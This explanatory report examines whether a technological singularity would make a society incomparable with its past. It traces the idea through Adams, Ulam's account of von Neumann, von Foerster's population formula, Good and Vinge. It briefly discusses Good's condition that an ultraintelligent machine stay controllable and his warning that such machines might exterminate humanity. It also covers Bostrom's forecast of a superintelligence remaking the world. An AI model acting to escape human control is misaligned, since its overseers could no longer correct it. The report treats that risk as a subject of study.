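# Whether a technological singularity would make societies impossible to compare with their past

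## What it means to say that a society cannot be compared with its past

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change ends human affairs as we know them, usually because machines have become more intelligent than people. Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the term, described it in 1993 as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Before his death in 1957, the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken in conversation of an approaching "singularity". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines able to design better machines would set off a rapid series of improvements. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted that the singularity would happen in 2045. Writers have used the word inconsistently, and AI alignment researchers no longer use it much,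 according to AISafety.info, an educational site about AI risk. Several technology executives, however, said in 2026 that the singularity had begun.

Many writers on the singularity describe it as a break in history. They usually claim that society afterwards will be so different that nobody can compare it with what came before. But anyone who says that two societies differ enormously has already compared them. So "cannot be compared" must either mean something stronger than "very different" or be only emphasis.

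In the stronger meaning, two things are incomparable in some respect when no single scale measures both, so that neither has more of the thing in question and they do not have equal amounts either. A village of 2,000 people and a city of 20 million are very different, but they are comparable in size because headcount measures both. Two societies might be comparable in life expectancy but not in how wise or fulfilled their members are.

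Philosophers of science have argued for sixty years over a similar claim, called incommensurability. The word means having no common measure, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* explains, and it comes from geometry. No unit of length fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square, yet the two can still be compared, since the diagonal is √2 times as long as the side. In 1962 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn applied the word to scientific theories on either side of a revolution. For example, astronomers who followed Ptolemy used "planet" for the sun but not the earth, and followers of Copernicus did the reverse. Kuhn spent years insisting that incommensurability neither means nor implies incomparability. Others define it more loosely, and Sankey's *Incommensurability* (2006) describes a relation of "incomparability,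 or limited comparability". But even the planet example depends on historians being able to compare the two vocabularies and identify where they differ. A singularity could make a society differ from its past as much as these theories differ from each other, and the two could still be compared.

### Four senses of the break

The claim that a society has broken with its past can mean at least four different things. The labels below are this report's own, not a standard scheme from the literature.

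In the prediction sense, people living before the singularity cannot foresee what comes after it. Yudkowsky (2007), an early theorist of the intelligence explosion, illustrates the idea with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play chess at its level. By the same reasoning, nobody could know what a superintelligence (one that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work) would do without being at least as intelligent.

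In the explanation sense, a society cannot be compared with its past when models drawn from that past stop working, whether or not anyone foresaw the change. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reports an example from the economist Robin Hanson. As long as computers complement skilled workers, better computers tend to raise demand for those workers. Once machines can replace them, wages fall along with the price of computers. A wage model fitted to the first period would therefore get the direction of the effect wrong in the second.

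In the measurement sense, a society cannot be compared with its past when no common scale remains for measuring both. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, expects IQ scores to become meaningless for minds "orders of magnitude more intelligent than us". The example is awkward because "orders of magnitude" already assumes a scale. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a mercury thermometer is useless below that temperature, but an alcohol thermometer still works. Eden's example likewise shows an instrument reaching its limit. IQ tests cannot establish whether intelligence itself has a scale that continues beyond that limit.

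Finally, in the identity sense, those who live after the singularity are a different kind of being or society. Biology has precedents, which Sandberg, following the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin, calls metasystem transitions. For example, cells that once lived separately became parts of bodies and came to depend on them. Some theorists expect people to merge into a "super-organism" in the same way.

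A society can break with its past in one of these senses without breaking with it in the others. Nobody in 1750 could have predicted the airliner, but anyone today can compare a flight of several hours with a coach journey of several days. Explanation can also fail on its own. A formula that had fitted world population for centuries stopped fitting around 1970, but censuses still count people in the same unit. A tadpole turns into a frog, which looks very different, but biologists can predict and explain the timing of the change and weigh both animals on the same balance.

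Kuhn's later work suggests why a society that could not be predicted might still be comparable with its past. He argued that scientists can make and understand certain statements only after a new theory arrives, whereas historians can recover older statements if they set their own concepts aside. If a singularity followed that pattern, its survivors or successors could compare their society with ours, even though we cannot now compare ours with theirs.

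Of the four senses, only the measurement sense literally rules out comparison, and writers on the singularity rarely defend such a strong claim. They usually describe the singularity in terms that presuppose a scale. Thorstad (2024) collects several examples in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosopher's critique. One pair of authors requires general intelligence two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, and the philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Both descriptions compare machines with humans, even though the difference is enormous.

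### Formulas that reach infinity

The word "singularity" suggests that mathematics might supply the stronger meaning. A mathematical singularity is a point where a function has no defined value. The Soft Machines blog post *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical* gives the example of 1/(t − t₀). As t approaches t₀, the denominator approaches zero and the function's magnitude grows without bound. At t₀, the function is undefined because the denominator is zero.

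Whether a growing quantity runs into such a point depends on how its growth responds to its own size. Call the quantity x and write dx/dt for the rate at which it changes. With k as a constant, three cases matter:

- Linear growth, dx/dt = k: x gains the same amount every year.
- Exponential growth, dx/dt = kx: x gains the same percentage every year, so its doubling time never changes.
- Hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = kx²: the percentage gain itself rises in proportion to x, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

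The table starts all three at x = 1 with k = 0.1 per year, so that at the outset they grow equally fast.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.69 | 100.00 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.72 | no value |
| 20 | 3.00 | 7.39 | −1.00 |

The exponential column comes from x = e^(0.1t), which is finite at every date however far ahead. For the hyperbolic column, divide both sides of dx/dt = kx² by x². The left side, (1/x²)(dx/dt), is the rate of change of −1/x, so −1/x rises steadily by k each year. At the start x = 1 and −1/x = −1. Hence −1/x = kt − 1, which rearranges to

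x = 1/(1 − kt).

With k = 0.1, the denominator reaches zero at year 10. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. It happens because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, so infinitely many doublings take 10 years in total.

Sandberg discusses the general equation dX/dt = gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) expresses how strongly a quantity such as knowledge feeds its own growth. At φ = 1 growth is exponential. At any value above 1, not only at 2, X reaches infinity at a finite date, though that date may be far off. With the starting values of the table, lowering φ from 2 to 1.1 moves it from year 10 to year 100. Growth faster than exponential does not always reach infinity at a finite date, however. Sandberg gives the equation dX/dt = (1 + log X)X, whose solution outpaces every exponential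 but has a finite value at every date. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy, makes the same point about "ordinary" super-exponential growth and finds no theoretical basis for expecting machine intelligence to become literally infinite.

Growth can accelerate in two senses. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, the amount gained per year, from relative growth, the percentage gained per year. Exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense, and it can be slow. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Growth accelerates in both senses only when the percentage itself rises, as it does in hyperbolic growth.

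An infinite value means that the formula has failed at that date. In the table, the formula then gives −1 at year 20, which is meaningless as a number of people or a stock of knowledge. Sandberg draws a comparison with Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which both contain infinities that mark the limits of the theory. According to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, physicists likewise use "singularity" in a black hole as shorthand for something that a better theory would describe without infinities. Elias, in an essay that calls the term "technological singularity" imprecise, adds that a singularity is one good reason to discard a model, but that scientists discard models for many other reasons, such as finding a more accurate one. Vinge's "old models must be discarded" could therefore come true without an infinity.

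Researchers disagree about what happens in the world when the formula fails. Some economists rule out any equation that reaches infinity, because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg objects that such an equation may describe the present well and stop applying later, when some factor it leaves out takes over. The physicist Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg cites, goes further and treats the infinity as a warning of an abrupt change of regime, like a phase transition in physics. The best-known test is world population. A 1960 model gave an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that the total will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The regime did change, but the change was a slowdown and came half a century before the formula's date. Headcount can still be used to compare populations before and after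 it.

### Published classifications, and where the break comes in

Eden defines the singularity by acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence together, rather than by infinity. He finds all three in every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century. An earlier version, by Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, named only acceleration and discontinuity, because they took superintelligence to be implied. Both versions make discontinuity essential. Eden explains it by comparison with the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing, so he means discontinuity in the prediction sense. But he allows it to last anywhere from a few hours to several decades, and a change spread over decades is hardly a discontinuity.

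His formula does show exactly what the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson disputes. Eden reports that Chaisson accepts acceleration and accepts that superintelligence may come, but rejects the discontinuity. Chaisson compares the energy flowing through systems relative to their mass, from galaxies through living things to aeroplanes, and sees no reason to think the next step more important than earlier ones. If he is right that this quantity tracks complexity of every kind, societies before and after the singularity could be measured on a common scale.

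Yudkowsky divides believers in a singularity into three schools. Accelerating Change, whose chief advocate is Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up because people use new technology to develop more technology. Its strong form adds that progress follows smooth curves that can be used to predict when future inventions will arrive. The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky attributes to Vinge, holds that minds above the human level would make the future different in kind. Its strong form holds that they would make it absolutely unpredictable. Good's Intelligence Explosion, Yudkowsky's own school, holds that intelligence that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong form compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size.

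Yudkowsky argues that the moderate versions of the three schools support one another but the strong versions conflict. Forecasting the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts the other two schools, because it assumes both that we can foresee what greater minds will do and that they will do it at the old pace. Only the Event Horizon school takes the break as its premise. In the Intelligence Explosion school, a break would be a consequence of the feedback. Strong Accelerating Change has no break in prediction, since it holds that we can use the curve to predict what comes next.

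Sandberg's list is the longest, with nine meanings found in the literature. Five describe a process or its product and leave open whether history breaks: accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, and an inflexion point at which growth begins to slow. Three others include a break. A "prediction horizon" is the same as the prediction sense. A "phase transition" to new forms of organisation, such as the succession of humanity by posthumans or machines, is the identity sense. A "complexity disaster", in which growing interconnection brings a society to a crisis after which it must follow different dynamics, comes closest to the explanation sense. The ninth meaning, infinite progress in finite time, would best fit a break in measurement, but Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible.

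What could count as evidence depends on these differences. Records of past growth are relevant to meanings that involve a long-running process, such as accelerating change. Sandberg doubts that such records can support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, either of which might result from a single invention that the records do not yet reflect.

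## Curves that ran to infinity: Adams, von Neumann, von Foerster and Good, 1904 to 1965

The earliest arguments for a coming break rested on records of past growth. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, the American historian Henry Adams proposed measuring the progress of society by the power it obtained from coal. By his rough figures, that power doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Over the same sixty years the power obtained from each ton rose three- or fourfold, so the tonnage must have risen only about 16 to 21 times.

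Adams thought the ocean steamer was the easiest case to measure. In 1905 anyone could buy passage on a 30,000-horsepower ship. He halved that figure for every ten years back to 1835 and got 234 horsepower, which he considered accurate enough.

A quantity that doubles every ten years grows exponentially, by a factor of about a thousand each century. Growth would be faster than exponential only if doubling times had been longer in the past, and Adams had no statistics from before 1820. He suggested a doubling every fifty years, or every twenty-five, for the eighteenth century, said that the choice mattered little, and carried the same rate back to 1400. He then replaced this with "the formula of squares", in which the force acting on one century is the square of the force acting on the century before. He chose it because it was simple and convenient, and he admitted that any other formula would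 do as well. The coal figures therefore support exponential growth at most, and Adams assumed the faster law.

Adams concluded from it that every American alive in 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power" and would think in ways unimaginable to earlier minds, which is a break in prediction. He also called this new American "a sort of God" compared with anything nature had produced before, which is a break in identity. But he did not claim a break in measurement, since his American of 2000 looks back at the fourth and nineteenth centuries, finds them "equally childlike", and wonders how people so weak achieved so much.

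Adams was unsure whether the acceleration would last. He thought the mind might pass into a new equilibrium, like a comet swinging past the sun, or burn up like a meteoroid, or reach its limits of growth like a plant.

### Adams's phases and their square roots

Five years later Adams attached dates to the idea. He signed his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" on 1 January 1909, and his brother Brooks published it posthumously in Adams's *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). The title refers to work by Willard Gibbs, a physicist at Yale, on the conditions under which substances exist as solid, liquid or vapour. Adams conceded that Gibbs's "Phase was not the Phase of History", but he took from chemistry the image of a sudden change, as when water warms gradually and then, at a critical point, turns to steam. He supposed that human thought also passes through such points.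 He placed one around 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes turned thought from religion to mechanics, and another around 1900, after the dynamo and the discovery of radium.

Adams assumed that thought in each phase moves at the square of its speed in the phase before. He then took the length of each phase, in years, to be the square root of the length of the one before:

- The Religious Phase lasted 300² = 90,000 years and ended in 1600.
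- The Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900.
- The Electric Phase would last √300 years, which he gave as about 17½, and end in 1917.
- The Ethereal Phase, named after the ether that physicists then believed to fill space, would last √17.5 years, or about four, and end in 1921.

Thought would then reach "the limit of its possibilities". Adams also considered that the Mechanical Phase might run another hundred years, lasting 400 years in all and ending in 2000. The Electric Phase would then last √400 = 20 years and the Ethereal Phase √20, or about 4½, which gives an alternative end date of about 2025. He called the difference between the two dates negligible.

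These dates depend on Adams counting in years, and nothing in history makes the year the right unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so in months the Electric Phase would last five years and end in 1905. The Ethereal Phase would then last less than eight months, and the whole sequence would have ended before Adams wrote the essay. If he had counted in decades, it would have ended around 1978.

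The sequence also does not reach infinity at a finite date, as hyperbolic growth does. The phases after the four-year one would last about 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.1 years. No phase would be shorter than one year, so infinitely many of them would take for ever. Adams reached a final date only because he stopped at the Ethereal Phase.

Adams did mention infinity, but for the speed of thought. He gave successive phases the values 6, 36 and 1,296, and wrote that the square of 1,296 was equivalent to "a straight line to infinity". The square is 1,679,616, which is finite. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes Adams as an overlooked forerunner of the singularity movement and reports that he expected this line by 2025 at the latest. In Adams's essay, however, the line stands for the whole twentieth century, and 2025 is the later of two end dates for the last phase.

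Adams's most interesting evidence for a break is qualitative. He wrote that an average man in 1850 could follow Darwin but not the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, because "the later terms were not translatable into the earlier". Kuhn would say something similar about scientific revolutions half a century later. Adams was claiming that ideas from one phase cannot explain the next. Yet he applied a single rule of squares to every phase, and so assumed that one scale still applied after each change.

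Adams left open what would happen at the end. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, as the philosopher John Stuart Mill had foreseen, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with results as surprising as the change of water into vapour. A forecast that allows for either outcome is very hard to prove wrong. Adams offered it "merely for the amusement of guessing", though Brooks insisted that his brother was "intensely serious" about his philosophy. The year 1917 had already passed when the book came out in November 1919, and 1921 and 2025 have passed since. Human thought reached no recognisable limit in any of those years.

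### What von Neumann may have said

The word "singularity", which Adams never used, first appears in this history in a sentence by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, a friend of John von Neumann for 25 years. In the memorial article *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it made to human life. This progress, he wrote, gave "the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

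The sentence is second-hand. Ulam did not put it in quotation marks, date the conversation, or say which speaker chose the word. When Ulam (1957) sent an early draft of the article to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the institute where von Neumann had worked, he explained that he had written it in haste and not yet corrected it. Later writers have been more definite; Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), for example, says that von Neumann himself used the term.

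"The race" here means the human species. Nothing in the sentence refers to a competition between countries or companies.

The claim in Ulam's wording is smaller than its reputation suggests. It describes an appearance and gives no date, no measured quantity and no cause apart from technology in general. The break it describes is closest to the identity sense, because a way of life ends.

Both men were mathematicians, so "essential singularity" may be a technical term. In every neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, whereas 1/(t − t₀) simply grows without bound near t₀. Taken strictly, the phrase would suggest a point through which no trend can be extrapolated, and so a break in prediction. But "essential" may equally have been ordinary emphasis.

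A page later, Ulam wrote that von Neumann knew ancient history in great detail and forecast events by "a sort of analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where its values are known. According to Ulam, most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War and the events leading up to it were remarkably accurate. After the war, von Neumann wrongly thought that another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately.

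### A formula for world population

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science*, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", with a formula that actually reaches infinity.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. As a population gets larger, its members compete for food and each leaves fewer surviving offspring, so the total levels off in an S-shaped curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be an exception because they can communicate and form coalitions. In the limit, the whole species acts like one player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better at overcoming hazards, so its growth per head would rise with its size, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

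The authors collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve of this type. With N as the population and t as the year, they found

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates differed from the curve by a root mean square of about 7 percent. The denominator reaches zero at 2026.87, in mid-November 2026. Naming an exact day was partly showmanship, since the stated uncertainty was 5.5 years either way.

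They also argued that the date was stable. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the evidence of his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves needed to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last observation, counting in calendar years since the birth of Christ, but over that span the population in their extrapolation rose from about three billion to infinity.

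The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates. Its last column gives the formula's yearly growth rate, which is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Recorded (billions) | Growth implied by the formula (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4 |

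The formula predicted world population well for three decades. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), its forecasts for the 1970s and 1980s were closer than those of many demographers, and the population began to fall behind it only around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The two accounts are compatible because the actual and predicted populations crossed at about that time.

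But the population growth rate had begun to fall much earlier. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who places the rate's peak in the early 1960s, soon after von Foerster's article appeared. His formula works only if the rate keeps rising. But the population started above the formula's curve and took about thirty years of slower growth to fall below it, so the forecasts kept looking accurate long after the rate had stopped rising.

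Critics objected at once. *Science* printed an exchange of letters, *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961), in which six correspondents argued with von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. According to IBTimes UK, the main complaint of mathematicians and demographers was that the model neglected practical limits on how fast people can multiply. If half of all people were female, every one of them had a baby every year whatever her age, and nobody died, the population would grow by about 50 percent a year. The formula's growth rate exceeds even that in the two years before its final date, which is biologically impossible.

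The original article had addressed a different version of the objection, that food would run out. It argued that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations, through several technological revolutions, and would probably do so for three more. It predicted that people would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". This reply deals with famine but not with the limit on births.

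Run backwards, von Foerster's formula gives a population of one about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began. He and his colleagues explained that their assumption about communication loses its meaning in the distant past, but they did not make the same allowance for the near future.

It is unclear how literally von Foerster and his co-authors meant the date. *Time* magazine took them at their word, and its article *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* credited von Foerster with "earnest and scholarly equations". According to IBTimes UK, other commentators read the paper as a joke about the population panic of the period. The prediction in the paper's subtitle was conditional. Population would approach infinity if it grew as it had for two thousand years. Von Foerster and his co-authors hoped it would not, and recommended a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the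 population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The world's birth rate is now slightly below half that level, although no single mechanism brought it down.

On 13 November 2026, the doomsday date, there were a little over eight billion people. An exponential forecast would have been far more accurate than the formula. If the formula's 1960 population of 2.8 billion had kept growing at its 1960 rate of 1.5 percent a year, it would have reached about 7.5 billion by that date. UA.News describes the failed model as exponential, but the model's error came from assuming that the growth rate itself would keep rising.

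### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, who had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war, argued for a break without fitting any curve. He had the central idea before the population article appeared. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a sufficiently good machine could go to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The fuller version is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has three steps:

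1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, which would set off an intelligence explosion and leave human intelligence far behind.

This changed what people meant by the break. Adams and von Foerster described a trend with no particular beginning, in which each year follows from the years before it, and they read the date of the break off that trend. Good named a cause: the process starts when somebody builds a machine of the required ability, whatever the earlier trend was. Slow growth in the preceding decades would therefore not count against his argument. Vinge saw the same difference between Good and von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of "normal progress". He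 considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and expected ordinary progress without it to bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

The break Good described is mainly a limit on prediction. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, but machines would design its successors, and he did not think he could guess what principles they would use. His statement that human intelligence would be left "far behind" presupposes a common scale, and he did not suggest that this scale would disappear.

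In the article's best-known sentence, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We* says that people who quote the sentence almost always omit the condition, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the sentence at "need ever make".

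The omission changes the meaning. If the machine does not explain how to control it, people still have at least one thing left to invent, a means of controlling it. The condition is also somewhat circular, because a machine that willingly gives such advice is already under some control. In 1959 Good had said that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He still wanted the machine built, and his 1965 article opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

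Good also thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* lists this forecast as closed and incorrect. It failed as plainly as the dates Adams and von Foerster gave, but with different consequences for Good's argument.

Von Foerster calculated his date from his formula, so when the date failed, the formula failed too. The formula was better supported than most, with two thousand years of data, a close fit and a plausible mechanism. But all 24 estimates came from before the growth rate peaked, so no method of fitting them could have revealed that the rate would fall. A good fit shows that a process has operated so far, but not how long it will continue. Adams's dates had even weaker support, since they depended on a choice of unit.

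Good's date was a guess about how quickly engineers would succeed, and his argument does not depend on the date. The slowdown in population growth does not weaken that argument, nor would another century of doubling coal power have strengthened it.

Good's argument depends on a premise that he did not defend. If people build the best machine they can, and it is better than they are at designing machines, it can produce a successor better than itself. For an explosion, each successor must do the same, with gains that do not shrink too fast. If every machine is 10 percent more capable than the one before, capability grows without limit. If the gains are 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and keep halving, no machine is ever more than about 21 percent better than the first. Chalmers, who credits Good with the basic argument in *The Singularity*, later tried to supply the missing defense.

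## Vinge's limit of prediction and the debate about it, 1983 to 1998

Good doubted that he could guess how later generations of machines would work. Vernor Vinge extended that doubt to everything that would happen once such machines existed. In a short column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, he called this limit on prediction a "singularity". He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world will pass beyond human understanding.

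Eden later compared the break to a black hole's event horizon, which limits what an outsider can see. Vinge compared it to the black hole's centre, where the theory itself fails. In 1998 he explained that he had meant "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary, not that anything becomes infinite. On that reading, he was claiming a break in explanation that a better description could repair. But he also said that a "prediction horizon" was part of what he meant, so he was using "singularity" for both the failure of a model and a limit on prediction.

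Vinge drew on his experience as a novelist. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to work out consistently how technology would change the world. According to Vinge, they had once set their strangest futures millions of years ahead, but they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was not far ahead. Even stories about travel between the planets now seemed to lie beyond it.

Science fiction writers found ways to work around this limit of prediction. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes several, such as telling the story through animals or through people the change has passed over. The hero of Vinge's early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is a chimpanzee with a link to a computer. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters spend a long period inside stasis fields, where time stands still. Meanwhile, out of the reader's sight, the rest of humanity apparently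 goes through its singularity and vanishes.

Novelists struggle to make brilliant characters convincing because they have to supply the brilliant remarks. A forecaster, however, can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting any of the moves. The novelists' difficulty is therefore good evidence that nobody can predict the details of a world run by greater minds, but weak evidence that nobody can predict its broad outline.

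### The 1993 paper

Vinge gave the full argument in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. *The Coming Technological Singularity* begins with a forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge saw four routes:

- Computers become "awake" and more intelligent than people.
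- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as one superhuman intelligence.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge thought that having several routes made the event more likely. The first three depend largely on faster hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and he based his date mainly on that trend. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the last thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates as well. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030, and the second date has not yet passed.

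The dates were less certain than the hardware trend implied, because nobody knew how much computing a brain does. At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons do far more than most researchers believed, in which case the gap could be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing the first gap would take 15 years, until 2007, and closing the second would take 50, until 2042. That 35-year range is wider than Vinge's whole window.

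Vinge also took seriously the possibility that the singularity would never happen. The physicist Roger Penrose had argued that brains rely on quantum processes that ordinary computers lack. According to *Excerpts from The Spike*, from a book by the writer Damien Broderick, Vinge replied that engineers could learn to build machines that use such processes too, and asked what they would build five months later. By 1998 he was more worried about software. In a scenario he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so every tenfold gain in hardware adds the same small amount. He ranked a failure to manage complex software as the second most likely outcome, behind a very sudden singularity.

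Vinge proposed judging how likely the singularity was by how the most powerful systems were built. If their builders kept to deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods that resembled biology, the singularity was likelier. The neural networks behind today's leading AI systems acquire their abilities through training, which is much closer to the second approach. By his test, that counts in favour of superhuman intelligence arriving, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can predict what would follow.

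Vinge asserted three of the four senses of the break. He claimed a break in prediction when he wrote of the unknowable, and a break in explanation when he said we must discard our old models. He gave the most thought to the third, a break in identity. He expected the minds of the new era to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows, so that they could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem. He thought the new era would not fit our ideas of good and evil, which assume separate and lasting minds. Even someone who simply lived forever, he thought, would have to keep growing and would end with little fellow-feeling for the person they had once been.

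Vinge did not claim that a singularity would make measurement impossible. He imagined a servant with "1000 times your capabilities", a comparison that requires a scale. He also did not think that everything would be new, and placed the later world in a long tradition of change and cooperation that may be older than life. He thought that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. These claims also describe in some detail what lies behind the opaque wall.

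### The comparison with animals

Vinge's main analogy came from evolution. Animals mostly solve new problems through natural selection, in which each variation is tested in the real world and the failures die. People can imagine several courses of action and test them in their heads, often thousands of times faster. Machines would run such tests much faster still, so Vinge argued that the new regime would differ from our human past as radically as people differ from "the lower animals".

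Vinge's analogy itself compares animals, people and machines by how fast they can test possibilities. It uses the known difference between animals and people to estimate the unknown difference between people and machines. The analogy also bears more on identity than on prediction, because people and chimpanzees are different kinds of being however well either can predict the other. To argue from it that people could not predict the machines, Vinge would have to add that animals cannot predict people.

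In an e-mail discussion of Vinge's ideas, which survives in selected posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney argued that we might predict superhuman minds in the limited way that insects predict people, at the level of detail our own models capture. He reasoned that insects probably understand nothing, but their instincts amount to a model of the world that includes people. A butterfly flees from large animals, and since some people do try to catch butterflies, its model is right often enough. Lice and cockroaches do well living with us.

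The analogy is also weak because it compares only speed, which Vinge did not think was enough. In his paper, he called a human-equivalent mind running very fast "weak superhumanity", and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he found it hard to say what. If he was right about the dog, the important difference is that people can think of possibilities that dogs cannot, which a scale of speed does not measure.

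### The debate of September 1998

Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity wandered too much to test any one idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people, including Good, to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. An open discussion then ran for two weeks on the Extropians e-mail list, a forum for people who hoped technology would transform human life. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later reprinted the debate in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

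Vinge was used to people doubting that a machine could ever equal a human mind. This group mostly accepted that it could, but they doubted that the result would be completely unknowable.

In a comment called "Singularity and Predictability", the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that he thought Vinge had combined: that progress becomes almost vertical, that superintelligence arrives, and that what follows is unpredictable. He saw no reason why the third should follow from the other two, and thought it unfortunate that people had made it part of the definition of the singularity. The third claim means that knowledge of the later world is unobtainable, which is much stronger than saying we have little of it. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because no present action would have foreseeable effects.

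Bostrom then forecast that a superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, he thought the economic theory of rational choice would predict some of their behaviour. His most ambitious idea was to forecast the future from people's values. People would create the superintelligence and could influence what it valued, and its technology would then let it remake the world to fit those values. A forecaster would therefore need to work out which values the most influential people were likely to hold when somebody built the first superintelligence. Each set of values would correspond to a state of the world that realised them as fully as possible, and history would settle into one of those states.

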